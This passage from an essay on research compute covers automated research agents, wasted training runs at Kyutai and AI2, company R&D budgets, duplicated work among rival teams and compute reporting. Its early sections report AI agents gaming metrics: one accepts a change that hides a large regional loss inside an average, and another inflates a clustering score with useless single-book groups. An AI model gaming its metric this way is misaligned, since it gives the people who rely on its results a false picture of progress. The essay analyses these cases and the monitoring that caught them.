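An agent that keeps the highest score would choose the aggressive version, even though its global lead of 0.0007 is within the noise and its boreal loss is over a hundred times larger than that lead. Averages can hide a loss like this. If a region made up 5% of the average, a drop of 0.086 there would lower the global score by only 0.0043, and a gain of 0.005 everywhere else would more than offset it.

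Srinivasan and Paragiri used a separate program to monitor the agent and have another language model evaluate each serious candidate region by region. This check rejected the aggressive version and accepted the gentle one. In another run, a detailed prompt already asked for regional checks, but the agent still worsened results in the boreal regions. They present this as one clear case and leave open how often it happens. The case also doesn't show that a second language model is necessary. A fixed rule against large losses in any region would have rejected the aggressive version too, if someone had known which regions to check.

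### Agents that do not question the metric

Amazon researchers ran the same kind of loop on book recommendations for twelve weeks. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), they report on more than 220 experiments with two systems.

One system sorts books into groups, which it divides into smaller groups at two further levels. Its main metric, weighted coherence, is

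0.5·L₁ + 0.3·L₂ + 0.2·L₃,

where each L is the average similarity of books within the groups at that level. The agent found that it could raise this score simply by allowing more groups. Smaller groups are naturally more alike, but at the deepest level many of them contained a single book, which made them useless for browsing. The researchers had to restrict the number of levels and add a measure of how usable the groups were.

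This improvement would have passed the tests for overfitting, because "use more groups" fits into a few tokens, a fresh agent could follow it, and it would raise coherence on new books as well. People saw the problem only because they knew what the groups were for.

Even with the extra measures, none of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre purity and group size together. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between these targets is built into the task. The 150 failed attempts are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may still be right. The same agents often got stuck making tiny changes, and they retried one training length at least six times although their instructions said it caused overfitting. Chandran and colleagues count about 65% of this system's experiments as productive and classify the rest as technical failures, repeats or marginal changes.

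The other system recommends books similar to one a customer has bought, and its metric is how often the top six recommendations include the customer's next purchase. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost hundreds of dollars, about 760 times as much as one on the grouping system. When the agent could change only settings and architecture, it reached 3.73%, just below the 3.79% of a version engineers had tuned by hand. When it could rewrite the whole training program, it reached 4.17%, and with two more agents to fix its code and suggest new directions, it reached 6.90%. These were successive stages of one project, so the later ones also benefited from earlier findings.

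The reported 6.90%, or 1.82 times the hand-tuned result, comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned result, so the choice of date accounts for nearly a quarter of the reported lead. Most of the gain remains under the average, which is the better estimate.

Chandran and colleagues say that this system could not suffer from metric fixation because it had only one metric. A single metric seems more likely to hide the problem than to prevent it. The hand-tuned version covered only about 17% of the catalogue, and the score did not reward extending it. But agents can evidently look beyond their metric at times. This one noticed the gap during an unrelated experiment and found a way to include the missing books by using their text. Nobody had asked it to, but it could not have seen the gap without the data statistics in its instructions.

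Neither system's metric had been checked against what customers actually did. Amazon had begun trials with real users for both.

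## How much of a project's compute goes to discarded runs

Few developers publish even as much about their discarded runs as Amazon's researchers did. The most detailed account covers Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that can listen and talk at the same time. Kyutai, a privately funded open-science laboratory, built it over nine months and gave outside researchers access to its training logs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on those logs to work out what the compute was used for.

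### What Kyutai's logs contain

Moshi has four modules. Helium, a text-only language model, supplied the starting weights for the main model, which takes in and produces speech. A tokenizer converts sound into tokens and back, and a data generator makes synthetic conversations for training. The logs cover 3,534 training runs across the other three modules, but Kyutai gave only the total and final compute for Helium.

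| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design and hyperparameter tuning | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final runs | Under 4% |

The whole project took 372 GPU-years (about 3.3 million GPU-hours), of which the final runs used about 14 GPU-years. Scoring models during training took 10% of the compute in the logged runs, some of it to generate samples for people to judge.

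A few large runs used most of the compute. Outside Helium, the 13% of runs that exceeded about one GPU-month used nearly 89% of it, and the 19 runs that each exceeded three GPU-years used 30%. Runs varied in size because they had different purposes. Kyutai's researchers tested early ideas in many short runs on a few GPUs, and debugging and fine-tuning runs were also small. Pretraining the main model on 7 million hours of audio took far longer, and some pretraining runs exceeded five GPU-years.

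The number of failed runs is a poor guide to the compute they used. Of the 3,534 runs, 1,472 failed, but these averaged only about nine GPU-days each. The 80 ablation runs averaged about half a GPU-year each and used slightly more compute in total than all the failed runs.

López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that the project consumed 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity and caused emissions equivalent to 319 tonnes of carbon dioxide, including those from making the hardware. They had no power measurements, so they assumed that the GPUs drew 95% of their rated power throughout. They acknowledge that 95% may be too high for debugging and early experiments.

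### Why the ratio of total to final compute varies

Helium's total compute was about 6.5 times that of its final run, and the main speech model's was about 40 times. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to the speech model's novelty. Developers of text models can draw on years of published experience, including scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from small ones, so they can test many ideas with little compute. Kyutai had much less to draw on for speech and had to run more of its experiments at full scale. It spent a quarter of the whole budget on early versions that differed substantially from the final design.

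The data generator fits this explanation. It is a variant of the main model, which Kyutai had already designed, and its final runs took 8–11% of its total compute, compared with 1–4% for the main model's training stages. The tokenizer fits less well, because López-Rauhut and colleagues count it among the standard modules, yet its total compute was about 110 times that of its final run. Its size may be part of the reason, since a team can make many more attempts at a module that takes little compute to train.

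*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a similar account of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its developers used 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82.2% of them on development, which includes tuning, ablations and failed runs.

| Training stage | GPU-hours (thousands) | Spent on development | Share of all development compute |
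|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 68.5% | 41% |
| Mid-training and choice of data | 2,481 | 97.5% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 92% | 19% |
| Training on example answers | 300 | 92.9% | 4% |
| Training on preferences | 67 | 97.1% | 1% |

Here too, the stages with small final runs used the largest shares of their compute on development, though a large share can still be a small amount. Development took 97% of the GPU-hours for preference training, but this was only 1% of the development GPU-hours across all stages. Pretraining had the lowest development share but used the most GPU-hours on development.

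An earlier study of Olmo models put development at about half of the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. That can only be part of the reason, because the development share for pretraining alone is now 68.5%. The earlier figure is also uncertain, since López-Rauhut and colleagues read the same study as assigning only a third of the environmental impact to development.

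Some of the gap between Moshi and Olmo 3 exists because Kyutai was a new laboratory, and its logs include groundwork that an established one would have done in earlier projects. The Olmo 3 percentages also leave out 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate synthetic training data on a different type of chip.

A project's carbon emissions are a poor guide to how much compute it discarded, because they depend heavily on the local electricity supply. Moshi's emissions were about 64 grams per kilowatt-hour in France, while Olmo 3's were about 346 grams per kilowatt-hour in Texas. Both figures include hardware manufacture.

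### Research budgets at three companies

Leading companies don't publish their training logs, but some of their spending is known. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute budgets went to the final runs of released models. The table shows their results alongside the two accounts based on GPU-time.

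| | Final runs' share | Total divided by final | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Under 4% | Over 25 | GPU-time |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10.4 | Dollars |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | 8.1 | Dollars |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 5.6 | GPU-time |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | 4.4 | Dollars |

For OpenAI's total, Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that investors received in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The assumption matters little, since the final runs' share would be about 12% with one year and about 8% with three. The figures include projections for the last quarter of 2024.

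The cost of the final runs is less certain. Most of it comes from GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Middle values give about $390 million, all the low values give $130 million, and all the high values give $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the budget, so the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the money is much more certain than the 9.6% figure.

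MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Over the 12-month periods that Denain and Wu used, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. These totals are more reliable than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's covers only services bought from other companies, not its own hardware. Final runs may therefore account for somewhat less than 12.3% of Z.ai's R&D compute spending.

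Denain and Wu had to estimate what the final runs cost. They looked at models released about a quarter after the spending, estimated how many calculations each had needed, and converted this into money:

cost = calculations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ calculations costs about $2.2 million. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost. For reinforcement learning, the article gives a utilisation of 5–20% in its main text but 1–10% in its appendix.

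MiniMax's high share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, close to the other two companies'. This figure is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them.

Some of the rest of these budgets paid for synthetic data, basic research or experiments for later models rather than discarded runs. Experiments also tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the calculations is probably smaller than their share of the money. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025, about half of its compute went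 to R&D.

All five ratios in the table exceed an earlier estimate by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They had little evidence for this. The smaller versions of GPT-3 implied a ratio of at least 1.14, and the developers of OPT, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, had put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

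### From discarded runs to wasted ones

None of these figures measures waste, because the accounts they come from list runs only by purpose or result. A discarded run is wasted only if the search would have ended just as well without it and nobody learned anything from it.

Some of Moshi's failed runs had bugs or wrong settings, and others tested architectures that performed badly. Ruling out a bad architecture can be worth the compute, as can debugging, which can stop a much larger run from failing. Kyutai did most of its ablations after finishing the final model, too late to improve it, but the results show other developers which components matter.

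The 71% that went to design and tuning is the hardest to judge. It includes comparisons that led to a better model and probably also comparisons between settings whose scores differed only by chance. The published breakdown is compatible with waste of 10% of Moshi's compute, if all the failed runs were wasted and nothing else was, or about 45%, if half of the design and tuning was also wasted on chance differences.

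A laboratory can save compute without settling this question. López-Rauhut and colleagues recommend debugging on smaller models, closely monitoring runs that use more than a GPU-month, and doing most ablations on smaller models or with shorter training. Halving the compute for ablations and safety analyses would have saved Kyutai more compute than its final runs used.

To separate informative runs from those that chased noise, a laboratory would need to record:

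1. the question each run was meant to answer, written down before it started;
2. the settings, random seed, validation score and GPU-hours of every run, including those stopped early;
3. the results of repeating some configurations with new seeds, to measure the noise;
4. the decision that followed, such as dropping a design;
5. scores on held-out data for the winner and for a random sample of the losers.

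Researchers could then fit a line that predicts held-out scores from validation scores. Under the basic model of selection, its slope is t²/(t² + s²), the share of a lead that is real. A slope near 0 would mean that the comparisons had mostly ranked luck. For Jordan's reruns of one CIFAR-10 network, it would be about 0.05. The slope shows whether the saved models differ in quality, but the laboratory also needs the repeats with new seeds to tell whether a configuration is better or only had one lucky run. The record of decisions matters because a run that correctly rules out an idea may not affect the winner's score.

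### Rival teams that run the same search

A laboratory can look up its own discarded runs, but competing teams have a reason to hide their failures from each other when only the best result earns a publication or a prize. Teams may then repeat each other's failed runs.

Suppose that 100 ideas look equally promising and exactly one works. Each team picks 20 at random and tests each in one run, without knowing what the others have tried. The discovery is worth as much as 200 runs cost. If several teams make it, one of them, chosen by chance, gets the whole prize. With n teams, the chance that at least one finds the right idea is

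1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is also the expected share of the ideas that at least one team has tested. The last two columns of the table are in units of the cost of one run.

| Teams | Runs | Different ideas tested | Repeated runs | Chance of success | Total value minus cost | Expected profit per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 59 | 21 | 59% | 38 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 160 | 83 | 77 | 83% | 6 | 0.8 |
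| 9 | 180 | 87 | 93 | 87% | −7 | −0.8 |
| 5, dividing the list | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 20 |

If the teams work in secret, four is the best number, but eight will enter because each still expects a profit. The fifth team, for example, raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points, which is worth about 16 runs, but it uses 20. It enters anyway because its expected prize is worth 27 runs, much of which would otherwise have gone to its rivals. With eight teams, nearly half of all runs are repeats, and the competition uses up most of the discovery's value. Five teams that divided the list between them would be certain to succeed with 100 runs.

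The model also shows why teams keep their failures to themselves. If the first team fails and publishes its list of failed ideas, the next team can choose from the remaining 80, and its chance of success rises from 20% to 25%. The first team gains nothing from publishing and may have helped a rival.

The usual reply is that parallel attempts make success more likely and bring it sooner. In the model, going from four secretive teams to eight raises the chance of success from 59% to 83%. If the discovery were worth 1,000 runs instead of 200, the best number of secretive teams would be 11, although 49 would enter. Real tests are also noisier than those in the model, so a repeated run can expose a false winner or rescue an idea that another team wrongly rejected. According to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023), a combination of solutions from independent teams is also often more accurate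 than any single one. This is a good reason to have several teams, but a contest benefits from it only if someone collects the losing entries and combines them too.

The evidence of duplication in machine learning is mostly indirect. *Position* (2024) argues that so many people now work in the field that even specialists in narrow areas study the same problems and reach similar conclusions. *MACC* (2026) attributes duplication to the rewards for priority and novelty, and expects large numbers of AI agents to make it worse. Neither paper counts repeated runs. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) describes entrants in language-processing contests who report only what worked, and others who withdraw when they expect to rank poorly. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted, but that figure comes from a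 2009 paper about medical research.

The AIRA2 experiment gives more direct evidence that sharing helps, since its eight agents did better on the same compute when they shared programs than when they worked separately. However, those agents shared successes as well as failures, and they had no prize to compete for.

Company budgets might show how much rivals learn from each other. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the leaders can skip experiments whose results have leaked or been published, so it should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction only if the estimate for Hailuo 02 is about right. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

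### Reporting compute and failed runs

Most papers give little information about the compute they used. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. It found the number of GPUs used in only 16.5% of the papers. The true share is probably higher, because the language model that extracted the data missed some of it. In a sample of 312 papers, the model found the number of GPUs in 116, while human readers found it in 172. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, about a quarter of the papers gave the number.

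Hao and colleagues also surveyed first authors. For 140 papers, they could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the number the author gave them. The author's number was higher in 46% of cases and lower in 15%. Respondents suggested that the extra GPUs might have run experiments that the paper left out. The comparison can't show how much compute those experiments took, because it doesn't include how long each GPU ran.

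Conferences that require authors to disclose compute tend to have higher reporting rates, according to Hao and colleagues, but other differences between conferences could explain this. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that 54.8% of papers at EMNLP and 31.1% at NAACL, both language-processing conferences, named their GPU model. Hao and colleagues say the two conferences used nearly the same checklist, so the checklist alone does not determine how much authors report.

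Existing reporting forms also make it easy to leave out discarded runs. The conference checklist reproduced in *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) has a question on whether the full project, including preliminary or failed experiments, needed more compute than the reported experiments. The paper answers yes to the checklist's question about compute and acknowledges additional preliminary experiments, but leaves them out of its totals.

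CVPR (2026), a leading computer vision conference, introduced a separate form for reporting compute. Only the hardware section is mandatory, and authors can decline to give data if they explain why. Authors who made several training runs are told to report the final model, so even a completed form can omit all the other runs. The form does not affect acceptance. To qualify for every compute-reporting award, including "CVPR Compute Transparency Champion", authors must also supply experiment logs, which are more likely to reveal discarded runs.

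These studies measure how much authors disclose, but not whether disclosure saves other teams from repeating runs. In the model above, four teams that took turns and published their failures would test 80 different ideas in 80 runs, instead of 59 different ideas. Real savings would probably be smaller, because a published failure can be misleading. Many of Moshi's failed runs had bugs or badly chosen settings, and a rival who read only that a design had failed might abandon a good idea. A useful report of a failure therefore needs to include the settings, the number of seeds and the amount of tuning. Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before they know the result, would make failures harder to hide, but *Position* reports that it has not caught on in machine learning.

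Morrison and colleagues propose that developers at least publish a multiplier, such as 5.6 for Olmo 3, next to the compute of the final run. This takes little effort and would prevent outsiders from mistaking the final run's compute for the whole project's. But it would not help rivals avoid repeating failed experiments, because the multiplier leaves out which ideas the developers tried.
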